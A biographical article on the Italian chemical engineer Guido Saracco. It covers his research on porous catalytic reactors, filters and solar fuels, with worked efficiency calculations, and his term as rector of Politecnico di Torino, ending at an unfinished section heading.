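# Guido Saracco: chemical engineer, rector of Politecnico di Torino and writer on technology and AI

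## Education and research on catalytic reactors and filters, 1989 to 2007

Guido Saracco is an Italian chemical engineer who was rector (the elected head) of Politecnico di Torino, the technical university of his home city, from March 2018 to March 2024. He has since written for general readers about technology and artificial intelligence, and in November 2026 he announced that he would run for mayor of Turin. His views on these subjects draw interest because he came to them after some thirty years of laboratory research and six years as rector.

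### Degree, doctorate and academic ranks

Saracco was born in Turin on 24 November 1965. According to Politecnico di Torino's March 2018 *Curriculum vitae di Guido Saracco*, he graduated there in chemical engineering on 16 October 1989, with full marks, honours and a commendation that his thesis deserved printing. He held scholarships from the companies Eniricerche and Acetati, and worked on a doctorate in the same field from 1991 to 1994. He spent almost a year of that time, in 1992 and 1993, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, in the group of the chemical engineer Wim van Swaaij. He received the doctorate in 1995, though an earlier version of the CV gives 1994, the year his doctoral work ended.

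Italian universities at that time had three permanent ranks, and Saracco won each of them in a competition. The lowest was *ricercatore*, or researcher, which Enel Foundation's *Prof. Guido Saracco* translates as assistant professor. He won a post at that rank in June 1994, before he received his doctorate, and the university confirmed his appointment in November 1997. In March 2000 he became associate professor, the middle rank, in the design of chemical plants. He won the competition for full professor (*professore ordinario*), the highest rank, in 2002 and took up the chair in industrial and technological chemistry at the beginning of 2003, when he was 37.

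### Catalysis and the porous barrier reactor

Most of his research in those years was on catalysis. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and is left unchanged. Propane and oxygen can stay mixed at room temperature for years without reacting, because strong bonds in their molecules must break before new ones can form. On platinum, the molecules attach to the metal, their bonds loosen, and the propane burns without a flame at a few hundred degrees. Only the metal's surface takes part, so chemists spread tiny particles of the metal over a porous ceramic with a very large internal surface area.

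In an ordinary catalytic reactor the gases mix first and then pass over the catalyst. With a fuel and air this carries two risks. The mixture can explode, and the reaction can run away, since heat makes it go faster and a faster reaction gives off more heat, until the catalyst is ruined. Saracco's doctorate dealt with an arrangement that avoids both, the porous barrier reactor. Its porous wall carries the catalyst, and the two gases enter the wall from opposite sides and react inside it. (The research papers use the name "membrane reactor with separate feed of reactants".)

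Before Saracco, Sloot (1991) had studied the idea at Twente in *Development of a non-permselective membrane reactor for catalytic gas phase reactions*, a thesis that van Swaaij supervised. Veldsink, van Damme and colleagues (1992) then argued for it on safety grounds in *A catalytically active membrane reactor for fast, exothermic, heterogeneously catalysed reactions*. The two gases never mix outside the wall, so no explosive mixture builds up. The overall rate depends on how quickly the gases diffuse through the pores, and diffusion speeds up only slightly with temperature, which removes the feedback that causes a runaway reaction.

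The useful property is that the gases always arrive in the proportion that the reaction needs, whatever their concentrations outside. Propane shows why. It burns according to

C₃H₈ + 5 O₂ → 3 CO₂ + 4 H₂O

so each molecule of propane needs five of oxygen. Take a flat wall of thickness L with propane on the left and oxygen on the right, and suppose the reaction is so fast that neither gas gets past the plane where they meet. Let that plane lie at a distance x from the propane side. Each gas diffuses from its full concentration at its own face of the wall down to zero at the plane. Its flow is proportional to that concentration divided by the distance, which makes c(propane)/x for the propane and, if both gases diffuse equally well, c(oxygen)/(L − x) for the oxygen. The oxygen flow has to be five times the propane flow, and rearranging that condition gives

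x/L = 5c(propane) / (5c(propane) + c(oxygen))

With 2% propane and 20% oxygen, x/L is 10/30, so the plane lies one third of the way in from the propane side. With 4% propane, x/L is 20/40, and the plane moves to the middle without a valve or controller. The extra propane reaches the old plane faster than the oxygen there can burn it, so the surplus travels further into the wall, where oxygen arrives more quickly because it has travelled a shorter distance.

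Doubling the propane does not double the heat either, because the flow of propane into the wall rises by only a third, from 6 (2 divided by 1/3) to 8 (4 divided by 1/2) in arbitrary units.

The formula assumes a flat wall, equal diffusion rates, a practically instantaneous reaction and no pressure difference between the two sides. It also leaves out the thin layer of gas just outside the wall, which slows the reactants a little before they enter.

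### The propane experiments

Saracco built a pilot reactor with van Swaaij, Jan Willem Veldsink and Geert Versteeg to see how far a real wall behaves this way. The Dutch company Gastech paid for the experiments. The first part of *Catalytic combustion of propane in a membrane reactor with separate feed* (Saracco, Veldsink and colleagues, 1995) describes how they prepared a porous alumina (aluminium oxide) tube, 10 centimetres long with a wall 3 millimetres thick. They soaked it in solutions that left a coat of finer alumina on the walls of the pores, then added platinum. The platinum amounted to 1% of the coat's mass, or roughly 0.4 grams per kilogram of tube.

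Propane diluted with nitrogen flowed along one face of the tube and air along the other, both at two litres per minute and 2 bar. An oven held the reactor's outer shell at 490 °C, hot enough that diffusion rather than the catalyst limited the reaction rate. The group then raised the propane concentration step by step from 1% to 100% and analysed the gas leaving each side, mainly to detect slip, which is fuel that crosses the wall unburnt.

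Under the simple formula, slip should never occur, because even pure propane against air would put the plane about 96% of the way across the wall. In the real tube, slip began at much lower concentrations, and the limit depended on which side the propane came from. None slipped through below 35% when it entered from the outside of the tube, but slip was noticeable at 20% when it entered from the inside. Saracco and his co-authors traced the difference to an uneven catalyst, which was more active near the inner surface, perhaps because some of the ingredients had migrated as the tube dried. Propane from the inside drives the reaction outwards into the less active zone, where the catalyst cannot burn all of it.

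At low concentrations, the measured flow of propane into the wall agreed well with the group's full model, which accounts for the tube's curvature, different diffusion rates and the gas layer outside. That layer reduced the attainable conversion by only about 10%. The mass balances closed only to within 15%, so the experiment supports the idea that the reaction plane shifts with the feed better than it supports any precise position for the plane.

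Such a wall has a modest output when only diffusion supplies it with gas. In the second part of *Catalytic combustion of propane in a membrane reactor with separate feed* (1995), Saracco, Veldsink and colleagues therefore raised the pressure on one side. The resulting flow moved the reaction towards the low-pressure face, so the gas entering from that side had less distance to cover and diffused in faster. Conversion rose by up to about 300%. Above a pressure difference of about 1 bar, however, a noticeable share of the gas passed through the wall unburnt, and the reactor began to lose the advantage of its design.

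Saracco was aware early on that good results in the laboratory would not be enough for industry to adopt a reactor. While still a doctoral student, he co-wrote a review, *Current hurdles to the success of high-temperature membrane reactors* (Saracco, Versteeg and van Swaaij, 1994), which found that industry still made little direct use of them. Its main example was the manufacture of styrene, a raw material for plastics, in which a conventional plant converts about 60% of its feed in each pass. A membrane that let only hydrogen through could in principle push the reaction to completion, because hydrogen is one of the products and removing it keeps the reaction going. But nobody could make a membrane that was selective, permeable, durable and cheap, and the three doubted that anyone would soon. Manufacturers could already make membranes that merely keep two reactants apart to suppress side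 reactions, but the three thought the investment would probably be too high for a slight advantage.

In *The catalytic combustion of natural gas in a membrane reactor* (2000), Neomagus, Saracco and colleagues later reported burning methane in the same kind of wall. They got at most about 15 kilowatts of heat per square metre without slip, but thought a wall designed for the purpose might do better. The reactor produced virtually no nitrogen oxides, the pollutants that form when a hot flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. At 15 kilowatts per square metre, a 24-kilowatt household boiler would need 1.6 square metres of catalytic wall, or about 250 tubes of the size used in the propane experiments.

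### Filters for fly ash and diesel soot

A porous wall with a catalyst in its pores can also serve as a filter, and in that form it solves a more ordinary problem. The smoke from a coal plant or a waste incinerator contains fly ash, a fine mineral dust, along with gases such as nitrogen oxides. Plants usually treat the two in separate units. In a catalytic filter all the smoke passes through the wall in one direction. The ash stays on the surface as a cake, which the operator removes from time to time, and the gases react in the pores behind it. To get rid of nitrogen oxides the operator adds ammonia (NH₃) to the smoke, and on the catalyst the two turn into nitrogen and water:

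4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The ammonia causes difficulty because some of it can burn with oxygen before reaching any nitrogen oxide, and some can escape through the filter as a pollutant. Saracco, Specchia and Specchia (1996), in *Catalytically modified fly-ash filters for NOx reduction with NH3*, used two methods to deposit a catalyst of vanadium oxide and alumina in the pores of commercial ceramic filter tubes. Their best filter converted 86% of the nitrogen monoxide, and 96% when they ran it above atmospheric pressure. Less ammonia also escaped, and more of it went into the intended reaction.

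Diesel soot requires a different use of the catalyst, which has to act on a solid rather than a gas. A soot trap is a ceramic block with many parallel channels, each plugged at one end, so that the exhaust has to pass through the porous walls between them and leaves its soot behind. The soot gradually clogs the walls, and the engine has to work against the rising pressure. Soot is mostly carbon, so it can be burned off inside the trap, but without a catalyst this takes more heat than diesel exhaust normally supplies. The trapped soot touches the catalyst only at scattered points, whereas a gas flows into every pore.

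Saracco's university lists a national research project from 2003 to 2005 on such traps and on perovskites, metal oxides that share a crystal structure and whose composition chemists can vary almost element by element. The best perovskite catalysts ignite soot well below 400 °C, about 200 to 250 degrees lower than it would ignite without a catalyst. The engine therefore needs less fuel to heat its trap.

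### BIOFEAT: hydrogen from biodiesel aboard a vehicle

By then Saracco was also applying catalysis to producing hydrogen, which he later tried to make with sunlight in his work on solar fuels. His first large hydrogen project, BIOFEAT, concerned vehicles and ran from 2002 to 2005 with European funding. It is the earliest project under his coordination in the list that Politecnico di Torino published in 2018. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, BIOFEAT aimed to design, build and test a device that turns biodiesel into a hydrogen-rich gas for a fuel cell with an electrical output of 10 kilowatts.

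A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity directly, without an engine. The one in BIOFEAT was an auxiliary power unit, meant to supply electricity for the lights, air conditioning and controls rather than to drive the wheels. *Hydrogen from biodiesel* (2005), a conference paper on the project, gives better fuel economy and lower tailpipe emissions as the main purposes.

The reason for making hydrogen on board was the lack of filling stations. *The development of fuel cell systems for mobile applications* (2006), by Van den Oosterkamp, Kraaij and colleagues, who worked on BIOFEAT at the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which no one buys hydrogen cars without hydrogen stations and no one builds the stations without the cars. Hydrogen is also bulky. Compressed to 345 bar, it holds 2.8 megajoules per litre, compared with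 31.1 for petrol. A vehicle that carries a liquid fuel and converts it to hydrogen as needed avoids both problems, but it has to carry a small chemical plant.

*BIOFEAT* (Sgroi, Bollito and colleagues, 2005), which Saracco co-wrote, considered two ways to begin the conversion. Thermal cracking uses heat to break the fuel's large molecules apart. Autothermal reforming passes the fuel over a catalyst with air and steam. Part of the fuel burns, and the heat drives a reaction between the rest of the fuel and the steam, which releases hydrogen. The resulting gas also contains carbon monoxide, and removing it is the harder part of the process. Low-temperature fuel cells have a platinum catalyst, and carbon monoxide sticks to it and blocks the hydrogen, so the clean-up stage had to bring the carbon monoxide below ten parts per million.

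All of this had to fit in a vehicle. Van den Oosterkamp and colleagues cite American targets for a larger, 50-kilowatt fuel processor for cars. Its reformer would have to process 200,000 times its own volume of gas every hour, compared with 1,000 times in an industrial hydrogen plant. Ordinary catalyst pellets cannot handle such a flow, and heat exchangers take up room, so the BIOFEAT partners combined parts that a normal plant keeps separate. For example, the reforming reactor also produced and superheated the steam.

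The work ran past its official end date. An Italian partner, Scandiuzzi, assembled the processor, and in June 2006 the Dutch group was still preparing to test it at Petten that summer. By then, several companies had given up on making hydrogen on board, although Renault and the fuel cell company Nuvera were still developing a version for passenger cars.

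## Solar fuels, carbon dioxide and university management, 2003 to 2017

In 2009 Saracco helped found the Biosolar Lab at Politecnico di Torino with James Barber, a biochemist at Imperial College London. Barber was an authority on photosystem II, the enzyme plants use to split water in sunlight. The university lists him as a visiting professor in Saracco's group from 2009 to 2014. According to *Remembering James Barber (1940–2020)*, a memorial article, Barber set up the laboratory with help from Cristina Pagliano, then a postdoctoral researcher, and they began by isolating photosystem II from plants to study its structure. Barber also wanted chemists to build an artificial leaf, a device that uses sunlight to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. He argued that because photosynthesis was "only chemistry", people could do whatever plants can.

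Saracco's earlier filters and soot traps used catalysts to clean up after combustion, which turns energy-rich molecules into water and carbon dioxide. Solar fuel research meant using catalysts to run that process backwards, with sunlight supplying the energy. His earlier hydrogen project, BIOFEAT, started from biodiesel and so still gave off carbon dioxide, whereas splitting water gives off only oxygen.

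### How an artificial leaf works

The device has two electrodes in water, and at least one of them carries a semiconductor. When the semiconductor absorbs light of enough energy, an electron breaks loose and leaves behind a positively charged gap, or hole. The two tend to recombine almost at once and waste the energy as heat, so the device has to pull them apart. At the first electrode, the anode, the holes reach the surface, where a catalyst helps them take electrons from water:

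2 H₂O → O₂ + 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻

The electrons travel through a wire to the second electrode, the cathode, while the hydrogen ions cross the water or a membrane. Another catalyst joins them there:

4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻ → 2 H₂

The membrane also keeps the two gases from forming an explosive mixture, much as the wall did in Saracco's porous barrier reactor.

The efficiency is the share of the light's power that ends up as chemical energy in the hydrogen:

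efficiency = (current density × 1.23 V × share of current that makes hydrogen) / light power

The lowest voltage that can split water at room temperature is 1.23 volts, so each coulomb of charge used to split water stores 1.23 joules. Full sunlight delivers about 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. A device that produces 2 milliamperes per square centimetre under that light stores at most 2 × 1.23 = 2.46 milliwatts per square centimetre, an efficiency of about 2.5%. If a fifth of the current goes into other reactions, the efficiency falls to about 2%. An efficiency of 10% requires slightly more than 8 milliamperes per square centimetre. This calculation assumes that sunlight provides all the voltage, so any contribution from a battery or the mains has to be subtracted.

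### SOLHYDROMICS and ARTIPHYCTION

Saracco coordinated two European projects to build such a device. The first, SOLHYDROMICS, ran from January 2009 to June 2012 and cost 3.65 million euros, according to *Nanodesigned Electrochemical Converters of Solar Energy into Hydrogen Hosting Natural Enzymes*, a page by Hereon, one of the partners. (Saracco's 2018 CV incorrectly gives the dates as 2011 to 2014.) The partners aimed to convert 10% of solar energy into hydrogen at room temperature without precious metals.

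Their first prototype used natural enzymes, with photosystem II at the anode and hydrogenase, an enzyme that makes hydrogen, at the cathode. They hoped it would run for a week, but according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project, it performed satisfactorily for 30 minutes, and its efficiency was orders of magnitude below the target. The photosystem II had stopped working. Light damages this enzyme in living plants too, but their leaves keep repairing it, which an electrode cannot do.

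The partners spent the last year and a half on synthetic substitutes. A second prototype, with a porous cobalt-based catalyst, converted 1% of sunlight into hydrogen and kept over 90% of its performance for slightly more than a day, against a target of a month. Much of the shortfall in efficiency arose because the catalyst made little use of wavelengths above 450 nanometres, which carry most of the sun's energy. It used close to 10% of the photons in the range it did absorb.

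ARTIPHYCTION followed, running from 1 May 2012 to 31 October 2015 with a budget of 3.59 million euros, according to Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *ArtipHyction*. It used synthetic materials from the start. The anode was bismuth vanadate, a semiconductor, with a cobalt catalyst. The partners aimed for a panel that would make 3 grams of hydrogen an hour, equivalent to about 100 watts, at an efficiency above 5%. They added ordinary solar cells in the unused spaces on the front of the panel to give the electrons enough energy without an outside supply.

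In the laboratory, electrodes of 1.5 square centimetres reached 5%. The finished 1.6-square-metre panel did much worse, for reasons given in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ARTIPHYCTION. In larger electrodes, more electrons recombined with holes before they could be used. Gas bubbles also collected on the surfaces. Each of the 100 electrodes had a light-sensitive area of 64 square centimetres, so only 0.64 of the panel's 1.6 square metres was active. The partners also fitted only half the solar cells the panel had room for, because the electrodes lasted longer at a lower current.

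CORDIS gives the panel's working efficiency as about 1% in one passage and close to 2% in another. By the formula, the panel's average current of 19.2 amperes, or 1.2 milliamperes per square centimetre, gives an efficiency of at most 1.5% in full sunlight. (Some researchers count the full heat that hydrogen gives off when it burns, which replaces 1.23 volts with 1.48 and raises the result to 1.8%.) The same current can produce no more than 0.72 grams of hydrogen an hour, so the partners' figure of about 1 gram is too high. A short CORDIS article for general readers, *Artificial photosynthesis for solar fuels*, gives the prototype's efficiency as close to 10%, but that was only the aim.

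The durability test went better. A module of five units ran for 1,000 hours and lost less than 5% of its efficiency. But the economics depended on a higher efficiency than the project had reached. The partners calculated that at 10%, a square metre of panel in Europe would make about 3 kilograms of hydrogen a year, and a buyer could afford to pay up to 200 euros for that square metre, including installation. At the same rate, a square metre at 2% would be worth about 40 euros.

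### Fuels and chemicals from carbon dioxide

By this time Saracco was also working on carbon dioxide. In *Chimica verde 2.0*, his popular book on technologies against climate change, Saracco (2017) traces this interest to a conversation about ten years earlier. Stefano Re Fiorentin, then director of Fiat's research centre, asked whether one could take carbon dioxide out of the air and turn it back into fuel. Saracco thought it quite unrealistic, since each molecule of carbon dioxide in the air is surrounded by thousands of other molecules. But he was already losing faith in hydrogen as a fuel for vehicles. Hydrogen cars had to store it at 700 bar, and nobody had a convincing way to distribute it. Petrol or methanol made from carbon dioxide would work with existing tanks, pumps and engines. Saracco adds that Fiat had a commercial motive, because such fuels would keep its engines in use for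 several more decades.

He coordinated Eco2CO2, which ran from 1 December 2012 to 31 May 2016. According to *ECO2CO2*, a copy of the European project data, it cost 4.7 million euros. The plan was to make methanol from carbon dioxide, water and sunlight, and then to combine it with by-products of biorefineries, plants that process wood and straw, to make ingredients for perfumes and adhesives. The partners later added an easier route, in which the cathode turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide:

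CO₂ + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → CO + H₂O

Some hydrogen forms at the same electrode. The mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen is synthesis gas, or syngas, which industry already uses to make methanol.

The best device stored 4.8% of the incoming sunlight as syngas and ran for about 1,000 hours with a loss of about 5%, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Eco2CO2. The partners counted this as 80% of their 6% efficiency target. That is too favourable, because the target was for methanol, and converting syngas to methanol would lose more energy. Methanol also needs two molecules of hydrogen for each one of carbon monoxide, but the device made about three times as much carbon monoxide as hydrogen, so a plant would have to correct the mixture first.

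Production of the perfume ingredient, methyl 2-furoate, fell further short of its target. The partners had reduced the target from 100 grams an hour to 100 grams a day, for safety and to limit waste. They made at most 15 grams a day because the catalyst failed quickly when they fed it a more concentrated mixture.

The partners acknowledged two wider problems with turning carbon dioxide into products. The market for fine chemicals is too small to make much difference to the climate, and the other ingredients may cause more emissions than the product absorbs. For example, a tonne of one kind of polycarbonate plastic takes up 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it also requires propylene oxide, and making a tonne of that releases about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Eco2CO2 tried to avoid the second problem by using biorefinery waste as the other ingredient.

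Saracco's next carbon dioxide project, CELBICON, began in 2016. It used electricity, which could come from any renewable source, instead of a light-absorbing material inside the reactor. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes demonstration units that captured carbon dioxide from the air and converted it into syngas or formate, a simple carbon compound. In another unit, microbes turned carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane. The partners also wanted to use microbes to make bioplastics from the syngas, but did not get that process beyond the laboratory.

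RECODE, which started in 2017, dealt with cement. Limestone, the main raw material, gives off carbon dioxide when heated, whatever the source of the heat. The physicist Fabrizio Pirri explains in Renewable Matter's *There's Good in CO2 If You Know How to Find It* that the partners wanted to capture the gas at the plant and turn it into carbonates that improve the cement.

Others have since made more efficient devices. According to BIST's *European consortium achieves record efficiency in direct conversion of CO2 and H2O*, the A-LEAF project passed 10% efficiency with a device that runs on sunlight and uses no critical raw materials.

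### Perovskite solar cells

An artificial leaf also has to compete with an ordinary solar panel connected to an electrolyser, a machine that splits water with electricity. Engineers can improve the two separately, and only the panel has to be in the sun. In slides put online by his book's publisher, Zanichelli, Saracco calls pairing electrolysers with cheap, efficient solar cells a very interesting option for the future. The cells he has in mind contain perovskites, but moisture and ultraviolet light destroy these materials. They have the same crystal structure as the catalysts in his soot traps, but contain lead and iodine or bromine instead of oxygen.

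In October 2016 *Science* published a remedy by a team from Turin, Milan and Lausanne, with Saracco as the fourth of eight authors. The team coated the front of the cells with a fluorine-containing polymer and a dye that turns ultraviolet light into visible light. The coating protected the perovskite and gave it more usable light, raising the best cell's efficiency from 17.3% to 18.7%. A similar coating on the back, without the dye, kept moisture out.

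The team then aged the cells for six months under ultraviolet light, first in dry argon and later in air at 50% humidity. Uncoated cells lost 30% of their efficiency in the first week and failed within a month. Cells with only the front coating survived the dry months but lost 82% of their efficiency in the humid ones, while those with both coatings kept 98%. Other cells with both coatings spent October to December 2015 on a terrace at Politecnico di Torino. They kept 95% of their efficiency through 27 days of heavy rain and storms. Each of these tests used only five cells per type.

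Saracco was not among the three authors who shared equal credit for the main work or the three corresponding authors, so the article shows less about his own research than the projects he coordinated do.

### University offices and the creation of DISAT

Saracco took his first management post in 2003, the year he became full professor. He was vice-dean of the university's first engineering faculty until 2005 and vice-rector from 2005 to 2007, responsible in both posts for planning and sustainable development. He sat on the university's board of directors from 2008 to 2012 and in its academic senate from 2012 to 2015. He was also part of the university's delegation in negotiations with staff unions for nine years.

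Saracco headed the Department of Materials Science and Chemical Engineering (DISMIC) from 2008 to 2011. He then promoted its merger with the university's physicists, which created the Department of Applied Science and Technology (DISAT), and he led DISAT from January 2012 to September 2015. Italian academics each belong to an official discipline, which determines the competitions they can enter. DISMIC covered eight of these disciplines, from metallurgy to the design of chemical plants, and the merger added four in physics, including nuclear physics and the physics of matter. Saracco also became responsible for the university's sites in Alessandria, which did research on plastics, goldsmiths' metals and bioenergy, and in Biella, which worked on textiles.

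The new department suited Saracco's research. An artificial leaf requires physicists to study how charges move in a semiconductor, chemists to make the catalysts and engineers to build the panel. His group included all three, as well as biochemists.

In January 2016 Saracco became director of the Turin centre of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT), a research institute based in Genoa. Pirri had directed IIT's Center for Space Human Robotics since 2011, according to SPE's *Fabrizio Pirri*. He told Renewable Matter that he had proposed redirecting the existing centre towards green chemistry and the circular economy. Pirri and Saracco then designed the laboratories and recruited 27 researchers and 18 doctoral students.

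The centre presented its new mission in October 2016. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Nasce a Torino il Centro dell'Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia* (2016), it had an annual budget of more than 5 million euros, half from public funds and half from competitive grants and contracts with industry. Its researchers worked on capturing and reusing carbon dioxide, on solar fuels and on storing summer heat for the winter. They also planned to modify microbes to make useful chemicals. According to his CV, Saracco was director until March 2017, although the preface to his book, signed that August, still describes him as director. Pirri succeeded him.

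### Publications, patents and honours

Saracco's CV of 30 March 2018 gives him over 500 publications in Google Scholar and 243 in Scopus. Google Scholar includes almost anything that looks like academic writing, such as conference papers and reports, and sometimes duplicates, while Scopus covers a selection of journals, books and conference proceedings. An earlier biography, IntechOpen's *Guido Saracco*, is consistent with these figures, crediting him with more than 200 articles in refereed journals and as many conference papers.

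The Scopus papers had 6,532 citations and an h-index of 42, which means that 42 of them had at least 42 citations each. A later biography, 5G Italy's *Guido Saracco*, lists an h-index of 52, but that figure comes from Google Scholar, so comparing the two does not show how much his h-index grew. The CV lists seven patents he co-authored, and the biography lists eight. By 2018 he had received and managed nearly 20 million euros in research funding.

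The Accademia delle Scienze di Torino, the city's academy of sciences, elected him a corresponding member on 13 April 2015.

### Chimica verde 2.0

Saracco wrote *Chimica verde 2.0* ("Green chemistry 2.0") in 2016 and 2017, and Zanichelli published it in October 2017. It was his first attempt to reach general readers. Its subtitle is about learning from nature how to fight global warming. The chapters cover the history of the atmosphere, natural and artificial photosynthesis, waste and the uses of carbon dioxide. Saracco published a second edition, *Chimica verde 5.0*, in 2025.

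His main argument is that a sustainable carbon economy will arrive well before a hydrogen economy, which he did not expect to be established within thirty years. Industry would capture carbon dioxide, preferably where it is emitted, and combine it with renewable hydrogen to make methane or liquid fuels. Drivers and gas suppliers could use these fuels without changing their equipment.

Saracco thinks plants recycle carbon dioxide too slowly, so people have to do the same thing faster. In his slides, he compares the 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon released each year by burning fuels with the 0.3 billion tonnes in the world's food waste. Even perfect use of that waste would replace only about 3% of the carbon from fuels.

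The plan still depends on hydrogen. It avoids having to store and distribute the gas, but someone has to produce it cheaply from renewable energy, which was the part that SOLHYDROMICS and ARTIPHYCTION had found so difficult. The conversion also costs energy. It takes four molecules of hydrogen to make one of methane, and about a sixth of their energy is lost as heat:

CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O

Saracco accepts that there will probably be no single answer to global warming, and presents these fuels as one of several.

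## Rector of Politecnico di Torino, 2018 to 2024

The rector of an Italian university legally represents the university, directs its teaching and research, and proposes its strategic plan and budget. A board of directors must approve both, and a director general runs the administration. The law limits rectors to one six-year term.

### The election of February 2018

The university's senior full professor called the election for rector in November 2017. The notice, Politecnico di Torino's *Indizione elezioni del Rettore* (2017), provided for up to three rounds. To win in either of the first two, a candidate needed more than half of all the votes electors could cast, so abstentions made winning harder.

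Electors do not all count equally. Under the statute of Politecnico di Torino, professors, permanent researchers and researchers on a tenure track have one full vote each. Other fixed-term researchers, technical and administrative staff, and the representatives of students, doctoral students and research fellows have a fraction of a vote. Slides that Politecnico di Torino prepared for the election give the formula:

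weight = 0.20 × (number of full-vote electors) / (number of weighted-vote electors)

In 2018 there were 795 electors of the first kind and 1,068 of the second, so each vote of the second kind had a weight of 0.149. Almost seven secretaries or technicians equalled one professor. The second group had 159 of the 954 weighted votes, or a sixth. Its share stays the same however large it grows, because each new member reduces the weight of the others.

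Three candidates stood in the first round on 31 January, but none reached the 477 votes required, according to Politecnico di Torino. Saracco won the second round on 8 February. In the university's official count, he received 518.84 weighted votes and Mauro Velardocchia received 261.86, with 20.95 blank and an overall turnout of 79.4%. *Elezioni del Rettore* (2018), the university's press release, gives Saracco 518.83 votes and reports turnout of almost 86%, which covers only full-vote electors.

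The count does not separate the two groups of electors, but Saracco must have had a majority among the professors and researchers with full votes. The 797 weighted electors who took part had less than 119 votes in total. Even if all of those votes went to Saracco, he still needed more than 400 of the 795 full votes to reach his total.

He presented his team on 16 March 2018, the first day of the new term according to Politecnico di Torino's *Presentata la squadra di governo del Rettore Guido Saracco* (2018), though Enel Foundation dates his appointment by the ministry to the following day. The team had 36 members: 13 vice-rectors and other delegates, 17 advisers on particular subjects and 6 managers.

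### Why he wanted to change the university

Saracco gave the fullest account of his reasons in October 2023, near the end of his term. *Inaugurazione Anno Accademico* (Saracco, 2023), the script of his last ceremony to open an academic year, begins with his own graduation. He had about forty job offers, but felt he had no trade and did not know what awaited him outside the university. He stayed, worked hard and rose fast in what he calls a relatively arid period, relieved mainly by teaching. That period ended when he began to lead a research group and then a department.

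He thought many graduates still felt as he had. He quoted a complaint in a 1968 student newspaper that Fiat needed two years to retrain each new engineer. When he prepared his candidacy, he found that the best graduates wanted to work for multinationals, increasingly abroad, although the state had spent about 200,000 euros educating each of them. Small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of Italian industry, had little contact with the university, and each side distrusted the other.

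Saracco blamed this on two developments since the 1960s. Student numbers had grown much faster than funding, so classes were larger, with less room for discussion and group work. Technology had also become more complicated, and universities had responded by dividing knowledge among ever narrower specialists who could not talk to one another. His remedy was to keep the scientific foundations of the degrees and add practice in working with people from other fields.

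Pay is a large part of the problem too. Saracco said that a new engineer in Italy earns at most 1,600 euros a month, about half the German or British figure, and new courses cannot close a gap that large. He therefore also wanted the university to help local firms make more valuable products.

This was the idea behind PoliTo4Impact, the strategic plan he presented when he opened his first academic year, 2018/19. Politecnico di Torino's *2018/19 Academic Year of the Politecnico inaugurated* quotes him as basing the university's action on "the achievement of a positive impact on society and the economy". Italian universities call such work their third mission, after teaching and research.

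### From the Festival della Tecnologia to Biennale Tecnologia

The plan's most visible product was a public festival, the Festival della Tecnologia, which the Politecnico first held from 7 to 10 November 2019 for the 160th anniversary of its foundation. Saracco hosted and curated the festival, whose motto was "Tecnologia è umanità" ("Technology is humanity"). All About Italy's *Festival della Tecnologia in Turin* (2019) describes four days of meetings about technology and society, in language meant for everyone. The economist and Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz opened the festival with a lecture on technology and inequality and received an honorary degree in management engineering.

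The choice of an economist suited Saracco's view of what a university is for. In his lecture slides *Unità del sapere e percorsi per l'interdisciplinarità*, Saracco (2020) quotes Stiglitz as saying that in a deep crisis only non-profit organisations such as universities can move society onto a sustainable course.

The festival then became Biennale Tecnologia. Two editions took place under Saracco, in 2020 and 2022, and he prepared the 2024 edition before he left office. By 2023 the university claimed 50,000 visitors and more than 100 events per edition, which can only be a rough average because the 2020 edition fell during the pandemic. The festival also led to a programme for schools, which Saracco later used as a model for bringing one of the university's new courses to secondary schools.

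### Communities of knowledge and innovation

When Saracco opened the 2019/20 academic year in January 2020, he asked the university minister, Gaetano Manfredi, to support "communities of knowledge and innovation", according to Politecnico di Torino's *"Comunità di conoscenza e innovazione" per superare l'attuale crisi sociale ed economica* (2020). These are sites where a university, companies and public bodies share buildings and work on one industry. They are modelled on similar European Union networks.

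In his 2022/23 speech, *Le Università come nuovi propulsori sociali*, Saracco explained how sites shared by firms and the university would work. He argued that Italian firms used to get by on small improvements made in-house, but that global competition had ended this, and most were too small to develop a radically new product alone. At a shared site, they could use the university's laboratories, build prototypes and retrain their staff, while students worked on real problems before graduating. Saracco thought giving students this experience was urgent because Italians with a master's degree typically find a regular job shortly before turning 30, when their British counterparts already have about eight years of experience.

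He also foresaw two ways the plan could fail. Politicians might insist on one community for every province and spread the money too thinly. The communities might also come to depend on subsidies, so he wanted each to have a plan for supporting itself financially once the initial funds ran out.

By then he described three of them, all in Turin, as fully under way. The one at Mirafiori, the old Fiat district, was for manufacturing and vehicles. The university already had 5,400 square metres there and planned another 16,000. For aerospace, the defence company Leonardo had just handed over a building in Corso Marche for fifty years, and the university planned to create 12,000 square metres of laboratories there. The third, for environmental technology, was at a science park that already housed several of the university's laboratories. In October 2023 Saracco called the process irreversible.

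### The pandemic

Soon after the January 2020 proposal, Italy went into lockdown. Saracco later said the university drew up procedures, rules, training courses and technologies to help businesses, shops, schools, sports clubs, charities and care homes reopen. He was proudest of the work on sport. Italy won 40 medals at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021. Giovanni Malagò, the president of the Italian Olympic committee, said that medal-standard athletes had never stopped training, thanks partly to protocols that the Politecnico had given "a tremendous hand" with.

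Malagò's praise is good evidence that sports officials used the protocols. Estimating how many infections the protocols prevented would require a comparison with places that reopened under other rules.

At the opening of the 2021/22 academic year, the first ceremony of its kind with a large audience since the pandemic began, Saracco spoke about how to recover from the economic and social crisis. According to Politecnico di Torino, he wanted engineers to propose sustainable technologies and to foresee their effects on society with help from humanities scholars. He summed this up as joining creativity and rationality.

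### Humanities and social sciences for engineers

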